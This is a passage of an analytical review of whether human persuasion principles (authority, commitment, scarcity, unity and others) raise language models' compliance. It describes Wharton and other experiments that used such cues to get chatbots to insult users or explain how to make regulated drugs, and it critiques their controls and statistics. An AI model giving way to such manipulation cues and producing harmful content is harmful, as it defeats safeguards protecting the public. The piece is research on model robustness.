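# Do human persuasion principles work on language models, and do they reveal stable, measurable susceptibilities?

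## Persuasion principles in people, and what it would take to measure them in a model

Persuasion principles are general tendencies that make people more likely to grant a request, whatever its merits. The best-known list comes from the American psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose 1984 book *Influence* described six: reciprocity, commitment, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. He later added a seventh, unity (Paychex, 2021).

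Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to write from text that people wrote, and researchers have tested whether the same tactics work on them. A group at the Wharton School that included Cialdini wrote the seven principles into requests to a chatbot. Others have tried flattery, deadlines and unanimous groups. All these experiments depend on an influence cue, the part of a message that applies a persuasion principle without adding evidence, such as a claimed expert endorsement. A model's susceptibility is how much its behaviour differs between a message with the cue and a matched message without it. That difference might reflect a lasting trait of the model, like gullibility in a person, or it might be specific to one message on one occasion. Psychologists have spent decades trying to tell the two apart in people.

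### The seven principles, and their use in fraud

Most of the standard examples come from everyday settings. *The Science of Persuasion*, a page by Cialdini's training firm, Influence at Work, describes waiters who brought diners mints with the bill. One mint raised tips by about 3% and two raised them by 14%. The increase reached 23% when the waiter left one mint, walked off, and came back with another. This illustrates reciprocity, the principle that people feel bound to return what they have received. Under the commitment principle, people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Homeowners who had agreed to show a postcard for a safe-driving campaign in their window were four times as likely as others to accept an ugly billboard on the lawn ten days later.

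Authority is deference to apparent expertise or office, and it makes strangers more willing to give parking change to someone in uniform. Liking covers similarity, compliments and cooperation. In a set of negotiation studies, about 55% of business students who went straight to bargaining reached a deal, compared with 90% of those who first exchanged personal details and looked for something in common. Scarcity explains why Concorde ticket sales jumped in 2003, the day after British Airways announced the end of its London to New York service, even though the aircraft was no faster than before. Social proof is the tendency to follow what others do, as when a diner walks past an empty restaurant to a full one. Unity goes beyond similarity to a shared identity, as when a graduate gives money because the caller went to the same university.

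Social engineers, who get money or access by manipulating people instead of breaking into machines, use the same principles. *We will make you like our research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) treats a scam as an illegitimate marketing offer, and several of the ten schemes in its survey use recognisable persuasion cues. An email that asks for login details in the name of a bank manager or system administrator uses authority, the offer of a free antivirus scan uses reciprocity, and a message from a stranger seeking companionship uses liking. Commitment builds as the victim finds the offer plausible and then replies. By the time money is at stake, the effort they have already put in makes it harder to back out. A caller can also set a deadline (scarcity), mention that the rest of the department has already complied (social proof), or pose as a colleague (unity).

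### How strong the human evidence is

The billboard result is far from typical for the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request is followed by a larger one. Researchers have run enough experiments on this technique to average the results. An early meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), put the effect at r = .17 and called it small even under optimal conditions. The r is the correlation between getting the small request first and agreeing to the large one. If half of all participants agree to the large request, an r of .17 means that roughly 58% agree when the technique is used and 42% when it isn't.

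The newest estimate is somewhat higher. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 37 effects from foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, such as volunteering or giving blood. The average was g = 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59), where Hedges' g is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. The 1984 figure converts to about g = 0.35. The average effect has therefore not shrunk in forty years, and it is near the middle of the range for social psychology.

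However, Ferguson and colleagues estimate that true effects vary widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.35. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one study in ten has a true effect of zero or less. The studies were also small, with a median of 74 participants. Of two statistical checks for missing unfavourable results, only one found signs of them, and correcting for them raised the estimate.

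Door-in-the-face reverses the order of the requests. The requester asks for something extreme, is refused, and retreats to a modest request. In the original 1975 experiment, Cialdini's team asked students in Arizona to take young delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo. More of them agreed if they had just refused to volunteer every week for two years at a juvenile detention centre. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in Germany with 410 people, compared with 72 in the original, and found almost the same pattern. People who first heard another small request agreed less often than those who had refused the extreme one, so being asked twice does not by itself explain the effect. The concession seems to matter, as reciprocity would predict.

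On average across studies, door-in-the-face has a weak effect on whether people agree to a request, and a weaker one on whether they carry it out. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) reported r = .126 for agreeing and .052 for carrying out the request, the second of which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reported .14 and .08 for the same two outcomes.

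A successful replication has some value in social psychology, where many replications fail. Genschow's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, recounts that a large collaboration reported in 2015 that it could reproduce no more than a quarter of the social-psychology findings it tried. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) discuss their own failure to reproduce a major paradigm from research on cognitive dissonance, the theory that people revise their attitudes to fit what they have already done, which is closely related to the commitment principle. They do not take the failure to refute the theory, because any single design has limits. A principle can be sound even if one operationalisation of it (the particular wording or procedure a researcher chose to represent it) fails.

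The 1984 review concluded that both sequential techniques work only when the topic is prosocial, and Ferguson and colleagues looked only at prosocial requests. Because the human literature is largely about favours for good causes, it gives little basis for predicting how a cue will affect a request that the recipient, whether a person or a language model, has reason to refuse.

### Susceptibility as a trait in people

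Average effects also hide the people whom a strategy puts off. *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* reports two experiments that repeatedly exposed the same participants to influence strategies, which allowed a separate estimate of the effects on each person. These estimates varied greatly, and for many participants a strategy had a negative effect. If such differences persist over time, susceptibility is a trait that a questionnaire might measure.

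Maurits Kaptein and colleagues built the Susceptibility to Persuasive Strategies scale (STPS), which asks respondents to rate 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims* lists five statements each for reciprocity, commitment and scarcity, four each for authority and social proof, and three for liking. An authority item reads "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures", and a commitment item reads "I try to do everything I have promised to do". The scale covers the original six principles but, as Collinson et al. (2020) point out, leaves out unity.

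Some evidence links the scores to behaviour. In *Can you be persuaded?* (2009), differences in susceptibility to the six principles were associated with differences in compliance when a request carried a persuasive cue. *Adaptive persuasive systems* describes how the scale was developed with 215 people, followed by a two-week trial in which 73 people received text messages meant to reduce their snacking. Messages worked better when they suited the person's scores. *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) applied the idea to email reminders in a field trial with 1,129 people.

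It is less certain what the questionnaire measures. Any conscientious person would agree with the commitment item above, even one who never falls for the foot-in-the-door technique. The items describe general habits, whereas a susceptibility in the experimental sense is a change in behaviour when a cue appears. In *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues therefore distinguish explicit profiles, based on questionnaire scores, from implicit profiles, based on a person's observed reactions.

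Modic and colleagues' Susceptibility to Persuasion II scale (StP-II) is broader. They began with nine existing questionnaires and 138 items and cut these to 54 items in ten subscales. Only a few subscales, chiefly consistency and social influence, correspond to Cialdini's principles. The rest cover self-control, premeditation, sensation seeking, risk preferences, attitudes towards advertising, need for cognition and two aspects of the need to be unique. A high total can therefore come from impulsiveness as much as from deference to others.

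The scale has good internal consistency. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different items are related and has a maximum of 1, was about .94 to .95 for the full scale among paid online respondents. In a second sample, 6,609 readers of a BBC website, it was .82, and alphas for the subscales ranged from about .67 to .82.

The link to fraud is weak by comparison. Modic and colleagues asked these readers which of the ten schemes they had encountered in the past three years, how believable each had seemed, whether they had responded and whether they had lost anything. The total score correlated at .246 with how believable people found the schemes, explaining about 6% of the variation. With the other subscales held constant, each extra point on social influence raised the odds of finding at least one scheme plausible by 37%, the largest increase for any subscale. The subscales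 added little to predicting who lost money or something else of value, while having responded to a fraudster multiplied the odds of a loss almost twelvefold. All of these answers relied on people's memories. So even in humans, a questionnaire with excellent internal agreement can be a rather poor predictor of who gets defrauded.

Researchers have given language models many human personality tests, but giving a model the questionnaire isn't enough to produce an equivalent measure. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) argues that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, never of the instrument alone. The same score could therefore mean something different for a model than for a person.

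### How a model comes to answer or refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This makes the model fluent but doesn't give it a consistent tendency to help or decline. The developer then trains it on example conversations and rewards replies that human raters prefer. Lin notes that this training can also teach a model to agree with people, because raters reward agreement. Refusals come mostly from this second stage too, since developers reward the model for declining certain categories of request. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and its probability can change with the wording of the request.

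The same prompt can produce different answers because the model gives every candidate for the next token a probability, and the software draws one at random, repeating this until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token and answers hardly vary, but Lin warns that this setting may be the least representative of how people ordinarily use the model. Earlier turns of a conversation also change the probabilities, and developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Because one reply is weak evidence about the model, experimenters send the same message many times and count how often each answer appears.

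### From a cue to a number

Counting replies gives a compliance rate, but measuring the effect of an influence cue requires a second rate for comparison. That rate comes from a matched control, a message meant to be the same as the test message except that the researcher has removed or neutralised the cue. If a message that cites a famous expert is also longer and more polite than its control, the length or politeness could explain a higher compliance rate. The extra group in the German zoo experiment guarded against a similar problem.

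The lift is the compliance rate with the cue minus the rate with the matched control, in percentage points. If a model complies with 30% of control messages and 45% of messages that name an expert, the lift is 15 points. Both rates are estimates, so the lift includes sampling error from each. With 100 replies per condition, the 95% interval around that lift runs from about 2 to 28 points. With 1,000 replies per condition, it runs from about 11 to 19 points.

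Floor and ceiling effects occur when a model almost never or almost always complies, so a cue has no room to show an effect. A model that complies with 85% of control messages cannot have a lift above 15 points, however strong the cue is. A model that refuses everything with and without the cue has a lift of zero, but the same cue might still work on a milder request. Human data have the same problem. About 37% of the BBC readers found every scheme highly implausible, so those readers can't be ranked by how believable they found the offers. In the 2025 review, door-in-the-face increased verbal agreement more where fewer people in the control group had agreed.

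### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that a cue changes behaviour on average, that the change recurs across models, and that models differ from one another in a stable way. The first requires only a reliable difference between responses to messages with the cue and responses to messages without it. The second requires that difference to appear in several models, preferably from different developers. The third requires that a model which is persuaded more than others on one test is also persuaded more on the next. A model's susceptibility is stable if its size, or its rank among models, stays the same when wording, task and occasion change.

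The average effect can be real while stable differences are absent. Take three imaginary models and two wordings of an authority cue, one that names a professor and one that names a government official:

| Model | Lift, professor wording (points) | Lift, official wording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 30 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

Each wording raises compliance on every model, by an average of 20 points, but the two wordings rank the models in opposite orders. A test using only the professor wording would show model A as the most deferential to authority, while a test using only the official wording would show it as the least. Stable differences would also be missing if all three models had a true lift of exactly 20 points. Sampling error would still make their measured lifts differ, so a ranking would reflect only noise. An effect that is equal across models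 is strong evidence for a general principle, but it can't be used to tell the models apart.

Models can also differ in stable ways when the average effect is zero. If a cue always shifted half of all models 20 points in the intended direction and the other half 20 points in the opposite direction, the average effect would be zero, but the differences between models would be perfectly stable. This case deserves attention because influence strategies had negative effects on some participants.

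Evidence for stable differences is also harder to collect from models than from people. Modic and colleagues could compare thousands of respondents, but Lin cautions against treating 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 independent participants. More replies make the estimate for that model more precise, but measuring differences between models requires testing more models.

### Reliability and validity

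Reliability is how far repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Repeat reliability, which psychologists call test–retest reliability, is how far the same test gives the same result on another occasion. For example, a researcher measures the lifts of twenty models in March and again in April, and checks whether the models come out in the same order. Alternate-form reliability is how far versions of a test that ought to be equivalent give the same result. It fails completely for the professor and official wordings above. Lin gives .70 to .90 as the usual benchmark for established human instruments, and reports that a well-tested personality inventory reaches .76 to .84 across eight weeks.

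Low reliability limits how well a score can predict outcomes, because the observed correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. In Lin's example, a score with a reliability of .40 can show a correlation of at most √.40, or about .63, even if the outcome is measured perfectly.

A reliable test may also fail to measure what it is meant to measure. In Lin's example, a clinical thermometer in boiling water shows the same maximum reading every time, which is almost no use for finding the water's temperature. Construct validity is how far a score reflects the characteristic it is named after. Three kinds of evidence for it matter most here. Convergent validity is agreement between different tests of the same characteristic. If a model defers unusually often to claimed experts when deciding whether to grant requests, it should also do so when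 answering factual questions. Discriminant validity is a lack of agreement between tests of different characteristics. If the models with the highest authority scores also give way most to flattery, deadlines and long messages, the authority test probably measures a general readiness to comply. Predictive validity is success in forecasting behaviour outside the test. The model with the largest authority lift in the laboratory should also pay the most fake invoices from a supposed chief executive. The nearest human counterpart is the .246 correlation between the StP-II and belief in scams, but it is imperfect because respondents were recalling offers they had met before they filled in the scale.

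## Experiments on requests that models should refuse

Requests that a model usually refuses are convenient for testing persuasion because researchers can count how often a cue turns a refusal into an answer. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Zeng and colleagues reported that harmful requests succeeded more often when reworded with persuasion techniques from a list of forty. The Wharton group then tested each of Cialdini's seven principles against its own matched control, first on one model and a year later on three.

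### One model and two requests

In the SSRN preprint *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, using two requests that it often declined. One asked the model to call the user a jerk, and the other asked how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote a message that used it and a control of similar length and tone. They ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of request, principle and version, or 28,000 in total.

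The cues were blunt. For authority, the user claimed that a famous AI developer had promised that the model would help. For liking, the user flattered the model, and for unity, the user said it felt like family. For reciprocity, the user claimed to have spent a lot of time doing the model a favour. For scarcity, the user set a one-minute deadline, and for social proof, the user claimed that 92% of other models had complied. For commitment, the user first made a milder request of the same kind, then made the real request once the model had complied.

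An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies, gave each reply one point if it did what the user had asked and zero otherwise. The judge was given only the reply, so the cue could not influence the judge as well. The judge did not check whether the chemistry was right, so "compliance" here means that the model tried to answer.

Across all cells, compliance rose from 33.3% with the controls to 72.0% with the cues. Meincke and colleagues give the rates for each principle, from which the lifts in this table follow:

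| Principle | Insult, control (%) | Insult, cue (%) | Lift (points) | Drug, control (%) | Drug, cue (%) | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9 | 72.4 | 40.5 | 4.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Commitment | 18.8 | 100.0 | 81.2 | 0.7 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Liking | 28.3 | 49.6 | 21.3 | 99.9 | 99.6 | −0.3 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2 | 22.5 | 10.3 | 85.4 | 92.3 | 6.9 |
| Scarcity | 13.2 | 85.1 | 71.9 | 47.9 | 77.0 | 29.1 |
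| Social proof | 90.4 | 95.8 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| Unity | 2.1 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 29.6 | 54.2 | 24.6 |
| All seven | 28.1 | 67.4 | 39.3 | 38.5 | 76.5 | 38.0 |

Thirteen of the fourteen lifts are positive and statistically significant. The exception is liking on the drug request, where the control already got an answer 99.9% of the time, so flattery could barely raise the rate.

The group then added three more insults and two more medicines, metaxalone and naproxen. In this larger set of 70,000 conversations, the average lift fell to 28 points. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the other six changed between analyses.

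Persuasion cues had a much smaller effect in a pilot on GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family. The pilot covered all seven principles on all seven requests, for 49 comparisons. GPT-4o complied with every control message in 12 of them and never complied with either version in another 10. With these 22 excluded, the cues raised compliance from 23% to 33% across the remaining 54,000 conversations. That 10-point rise overstates the effect in the whole pilot, because none of the excluded comparisons could have shown a gain. The average over all 49 is at most about 6 points. Among the comparisons that were kept, the rise was about 15 points for the insults but only about 2 for the drug requests.

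### Three models and six drugs

The follow-up study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2026. It tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three ran with reasoning switched on, so each worked through the request in text before replying. The study dropped the earlier requests for insults, and every request asked for help making a regulated drug or a chemical used to make one.

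The team chose the substances by a fixed procedure, starting from the US federal lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals. They sorted the entries by pharmacological category and tested every candidate without persuasion in a pilot. They then picked one substance from each of six categories that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. Three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions make 252 combinations. The team ran 500 conversations for each, or 126,000 in all.

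Selecting borderline requests solves the problem that spoiled the GPT-4o pilot, because it leaves room for the rate to move. However, the average then describes only requests that the models already sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. The rate might not move at all for a request that they always refuse.

Newer models often hedge, so the LLM judge used three grades: refusal, a partial answer that named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities, and a full answer. Two human raters also scored a sample, and their grades correlated with the judge's at about .73, which is respectable but far from perfect. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, adds that the sample held 70 conversations and that the headline rates count compliance "in some capacity", so a vague answer counts the same as a complete recipe. Mistakes that the judge makes equally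 often with and without the cue would shrink the measured lift, so they are unlikely to have produced the effect, though mistakes that depend on the cue could have.

Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, a lift of 16 points. By principle, pooling the three models and six substances, the rates were:

| Principle | Control (%) | Cue (%) | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25 | 35 | 10 |
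| Commitment | 47 | 83 | 36 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Social proof | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Unity | 23 | 45 | 22 |

Testing seven principles on three models gives 21 combinations. The lift was positive in all 21 and significant in 19. This is the best evidence in either study that the effect is not limited to one model, but the 21 results are not independent, because all three models received messages built from the same seven pairs.

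Individual results can differ widely from these averages. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request for instructions involving a steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% of the time when the request came from "your sister". That is an increase of 60 points, compared with an average of 22 for unity.

### What the controls hold constant

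The measured effect of a persuasion cue depends on the control it is compared with, and the 2025 controls are odd. All seven drug controls asked GPT-4o mini the same question about the same anaesthetic, but compliance ranged from 0.7% for the bare question to 99.9% for the liking control, which added friendly remarks about humanity and a polite request for a favour. Wording that was supposed to be free of persuasion therefore changed compliance by 99 points, while the average persuasion cue raised it by 38.

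A principle's lift depends heavily on the message around it. Flattery had a lift of −0.3 points against its own control, but against the bare question its lift would have been almost 99 points. The control is the better comparison because it differs less from the treatment, but models already complied with it almost every time, which left flattery almost no room to raise compliance. With a slightly less warm control, the measured lift for liking might have been very different.

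Some controls also contain an opposing cue. In the social-proof control, the user reports that only 8% of other models complied. The authority control quotes a man with no knowledge of AI, the scarcity control offers unlimited time, and the reciprocity control stresses how little effort the user made. The difference in compliance between the 92% and 8% messages therefore combines any increase caused by the high figure with any decrease caused by the low one. Separating the two effects would have required a third message with no figure. Without it, the difference is a fair measure of how much the model responds to the number, but it may overstate how much a persuader gains by mentioning it.

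The 2026 pairs are more closely matched. In the authority pair, both versions include a famous scientist and a stranger, and differ only in which of them asks. The social-proof control already describes the topic as common in university courses, and both reciprocity messages give the model a gift, but one gift took more effort. This close matching rules out many rival explanations, but it also changes what is measured. The 7-point reciprocity lift is the effect of a more laborious gift over an easier one, and does not show the effect of a gift compared with none. Another difficulty is that the authority and unity examples cast the model as a chemistry student in a short scene. The sister is the character's, so the lift may partly reflect the model's prediction of how such a scene would continue.

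In the 2026 table, the commitment control succeeded 47% of the time. Judging by the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, this control is just the question with nothing around it. It succeeded more often than the messages with cues for unity (45%), authority (35%), reciprocity (31%) and liking (26%). These rates are comparable because every principle was tested on the same models and substances. In 2025, by contrast, every persuasive message succeeded more often than the bare question.

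The lifts are still real, since the cue did raise compliance within each scene. But the paper also concludes that familiar tactics let a malicious user raise compliance without technical skill, and the 2026 rates do not support this for four of the seven principles. For those four, the elaborate framing seems to have lowered compliance more than the cue raised it.

Commitment has the largest effect in both studies and the loosest control. The treatment includes an earlier exchange in which the model answered a related question, while the control is a single message. The two conditions therefore differ in length, number of turns and whether the topic has come up before, as well as in any commitment by the model.

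A later experiment provides evidence against the explanation that any earlier exchange makes a model more compliant. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared asking nine models a sensitive question directly with asking it after a harmless factual question on the same topic. The harmless exchange lowered compliance on all nine, by 18 points on average, and on GPT-5 mini from 46.0% to 11.5%. In the Wharton commitment test, compliance by the same dated version of GPT-5 mini rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the content of the earlier exchange matters, specifically whether the model has just done something similar to what the user now wants. It doesn't establish whether the effect comes from something like a wish to be consistent or from simple continuation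 of a pattern.

### The same effect in two units

In the 2025 experiments, social proof raised compliance with the insult request from 90.4% to 95.8% (5.4 points) and with the drug request from 1.0% to 17.5% (16.5 points). Measured in percentage points, its effect was about three times as large on the drug request.

However, lifts are compressed near 0% and 100%, so many researchers prefer odds ratios. The odds of complying are the share of replies that comply divided by the share that don't. For the insult, the odds rose from 0.904/0.096, or 9.4, to 0.958/0.042, or 22.8, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.4. For the drug request, they rose from 0.010/0.990 to 0.175/0.825, which gives an odds ratio of 21. By this measure, the cue looks almost nine times as strong on the drug request as on the insult.

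By a third measure, the share of refusals that a cue overcomes, the result reverses and the cue worked better on the insult request. In the control condition, 9.6% of insult conversations ended without compliance, and the cue converted 5.4 percentage points of those, or 56%. For the drug request, 99% of control conversations ended without compliance, and the cue converted 17% of those.

All three calculations are correct and use the same four percentages. The lift best shows how many extra replies a cue produces, while the odds ratio is often better for comparing requests with different baselines. But an odds ratio from a very low baseline is imprecise. The 1.0% represents only 10 of 1,000 conversations, so the 95% interval around the ratio of 21 runs from about 11 to 40.

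How well the 2026 average applies to other requests also depends on their baseline compliance rates. The pooled rates of 35.3% and 51.3% give an odds ratio of 1.9, slightly less than the doubling of the odds that Knowledge at Wharton reported. If a cue multiplied the odds by 1.9 for every request, it would raise compliance by 16 percentage points at the 2026 baseline of 35.3%, but by less than one point for a request that a model grants 1% of the time. Nobody has shown that the ratio is constant across requests, but the calculation illustrates why borderline requests produce large increases in compliance.

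### Whether the same principles keep coming out on top

If each principle had a characteristic strength, the principles with the largest lifts on one request should also have the largest lifts on another. The 2025 table allows a rough check. Ordered from the largest lift to the smallest, the principles rank as follows:

| Principle | Rank, insult | Rank, drug | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
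| Commitment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scarcity | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unity | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Authority | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Liking | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Reciprocity | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Social proof | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With seven items and squared rank differences that sum to 14, it equals 1 − (6 × 14)/(7 × 48), or .75. The same calculation gives a correlation of about .70 between the two studies. In 2025, averaging the two requests gives the order commitment, authority, scarcity, unity, social proof, liking and reciprocity. In 2026, commitment is again first, followed by unity, social proof, authority and scarcity, with liking and reciprocity tied for last.

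Both correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only seven points, though they look encouraging given that the second study changed the models, the drugs and the wording all at once. If the seven principles fell in a random order, a correlation at least as far from zero as .75 would occur about 7% of the time. An approximate 95% interval for the .75 correlation runs from roughly zero to .96, and the interval for .70 starts slightly below zero. Running more conversations would not narrow either interval much, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of principles.

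Excluding commitment lowers the correlation between the insult and drug requests to .60 and the correlation between the studies to about .52. Ranking the principles by odds ratio instead of lift also lowers the correlation between the two requests, to .50.

These correlations compare principles, not models, so even a correlation of 1 would not show whether some models are more persuadable than others. The 2025 preprint used only one model in its main experiment, so it cannot address that question. The 2026 paper used three, but three models can fall into the same order on two tests by chance one time in six.

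The authors warn against reading either table as a ranking of principles. They tuned the 2025 messages separately for each principle to avoid floor and ceiling effects, so a large effect may reflect a well-chosen sentence rather than a stronger principle. Each study also uses only one pair of messages per principle, which may be too few to measure its effect reliably.

### When a model notices the tactic

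The 2026 messages were subtler than the 2025 ones because blunt cues had stopped working. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan in an interview that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, they "rebel against it and do the opposite", and compliance rates "plummet". Some models responded that time pressure would not work on them. For the scarcity cue, the researchers eventually placed the deadline among routine details, where it looked less like pressure.

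The models' written reasoning fits this account. Meincke and colleagues report that the models sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning, and one wrote that the user was trying to butter it up. The researchers compare this to how people become harder to persuade once they recognise a sales technique.

The evidence for backfiring is weaker than the evidence for the main effect. The claim that compliance plummets comes from an interview and doesn't include compliance rates. A model may also be more likely to comment on manipulation when it already treats the request as suspicious, so the suspicion could cause both the comment and the refusal. A proper test would give models the same cue in obvious and disguised forms and compare both with a neutral message.

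Even so, the admission changes how to read the 21 positive lifts. If the researchers revised the scarcity cue after seeing blunter versions fail, the result shows that some wording of scarcity works on these models, but not that a typical deadline does. The discarded versions might well have had negative lifts. Jordan describes the 2026 study as preregistered, which guards against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards but not against choosing a favourable wording beforehand.

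Meincke and Shapiro also said in the interview that a survey of people makes a model more likely to go along with a request, while a survey of AIs "has no effect". This seems to conflict with the group's own 2025 data, in which the social-proof prompts used figures about other language models and compliance rose on both requests. The remark may apply only to newer models, but it is another sign that the results depend on details that the name of the principle leaves out.

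### The case that the effect is durable

Meincke and colleagues argue that susceptibility to persuasion is a lasting property of language models and not limited to an earlier generation. They note that it appeared in models from three companies with different approaches to safety, across six substances, and with reasoning switched on. The cause they propose, training on human text and then on human ratings, also applies to language models generally. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

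It is plausible that some cues will go on working, but the claim that the effect has a lasting size is much weaker, given a fall from 39 points to 16 in under a year. The authors attribute the fall to the first study's smaller, non-reasoning model and its easier request, the insult. The difference in requests does not fit the 2025 table, where the lift on the drug request (38 points) was almost the same as the lift on the insult (39), although the drug, lidocaine, is a milder subject than the opioid and the steroid of 2026. Reasoning cannot fully explain the fall either, because GPT-4o was also not a reasoning model and its lift was already down to 10 points on the most favourable count.

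Model size may matter more. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are smaller models in their families, and in the one comparison within a family, GPT-4o was more resistant than the smaller GPT-4o mini. The Wharton experiments therefore do not show whether the largest models of 2026 respond to the same cues.

The preprint acknowledged most of this, including that it tested only standard prompts in English, that minor changes of wording might be less effective, and that other models would have different baselines. It also noted that the 2025 effects were about ten times as large as those typical of social science, which is as much a reason for caution as for excitement. The average increase in 2026, from 35% to 51%, is about the same size as the older estimate for the foot-in-the-door technique in people, although that estimate comes from favours for good causes.

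### An independent test with a different technique

Jordan investigated a question similar to that of the Wharton studies, without replicating them, in a larger group of models that included all three from the 2026 paper. The experiment used the door-in-the-face technique, in which the user makes an extreme request and, after the model refuses, follows it with a modest one.

The modest requests were 60 questions, each asking for one unflattering opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. The extreme version demanded a complete ranking, presented as objectively correct, with an insult for anyone who disagreed. Jordan asked every model every question ten times in each condition, and counted an answer as compliance only if two LLM judges from other companies agreed that it was.

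The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the questions when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the extreme version. Three other Anthropic models also answered more. The rate fell by between 15.5 and 23 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and barely changed for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. None of the three Wharton models became significantly more compliant.

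Floor and ceiling effects can't explain the split, since Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 24.7%, close to Opus 5, and dropped to 1.7%. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a retreat mentioned a persuasion tactic, so there is no sign that the models that became less compliant had recognized the tactic. A cue can therefore backfire without any visible detection. This does not contradict Meincke and Shapiro, whose observations concern other cues.

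Jordan also included a condition in which the model first refused an extreme request about something unrelated. All nine models complied more often after refusing an extreme version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one, and the difference was significant on seven. The concession therefore seems to help on every model, much as it did in the human experiments. Having just refused something has a less consistent effect, raising later compliance on two of the Opus models and lowering it on most of the others. So part of the human effect can recur across models even when the technique as a whole does not.

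The opinion questions are a narrow set, which Jordan selected because Opus 5 refused them at least some of the time. A second test used requests from public benchmarks that each model refused only some of the time. In this test, the retreat did not significantly increase any model's compliance, and the point estimate for Opus 5 was a 13-point decrease, compared with a 36.5-point increase on the opinion questions. The second test was smaller, with only one conversation per request in each condition, but the difference is large.

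Jordan attributes the difference to the kind of response requested. Most of the benchmark requests were for something usable, such as instructions or a text to send, while the opinion questions called only for a judgement. When Jordan had 265 of the refused requests rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them on every attempt. No influence cue in any of these experiments had an effect as consistent as this rewriting. A single score for a model's susceptibility to the technique is also hard to defend, because Opus 5 had the largest gain of the nine models on one kind of request and no gain on the other.

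## Experiments that try to change a model's answers and judgments

Experiments on refusals measure the combined effect of a cue and a model's safety training. Other researchers have used tasks that models don't normally refuse, and tried to change a model's answer to a factual question, its verdict in a dispute, or its choice between two conflicting instructions. One difficulty with these experiments is that a model is sometimes right to change its answer.

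### An early comparison with people

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a model could stand in for people in research on influence. They used a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. Their first experiment concerned the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. A thousand people and a thousand simulated participants rated statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, then rated a second set that repeated some of them. GPT-3 had no memory between prompts, so the second prompt restated its earlier ratings.

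For a statement in the middle of the six-point truth scale, earlier exposure raised the rating by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. In both people and GPT-3, exposure did not raise ratings of interest, sentiment or importance, and it had no effect on truth ratings when the person or model had already rated the same statement for truth.

The second experiment repeated a 15-country study of 7,286 people with 2,153 participants simulated by GPT-3. Each participant read a news article about falling purchasing power. Blaming politicians made the article more persuasive to both people and GPT-3, while blaming immigrants made it less persuasive, which was unexpected in the human study. But GPT-3's ratings shifted by 0.48 and −0.93 points on a seven-point scale, six to eight times as much as people's (0.08 and −0.12). GPT-3 also did not reproduce the finding that both kinds of blame did more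 to encourage political action among people who felt deprived.

### False claims from an expert

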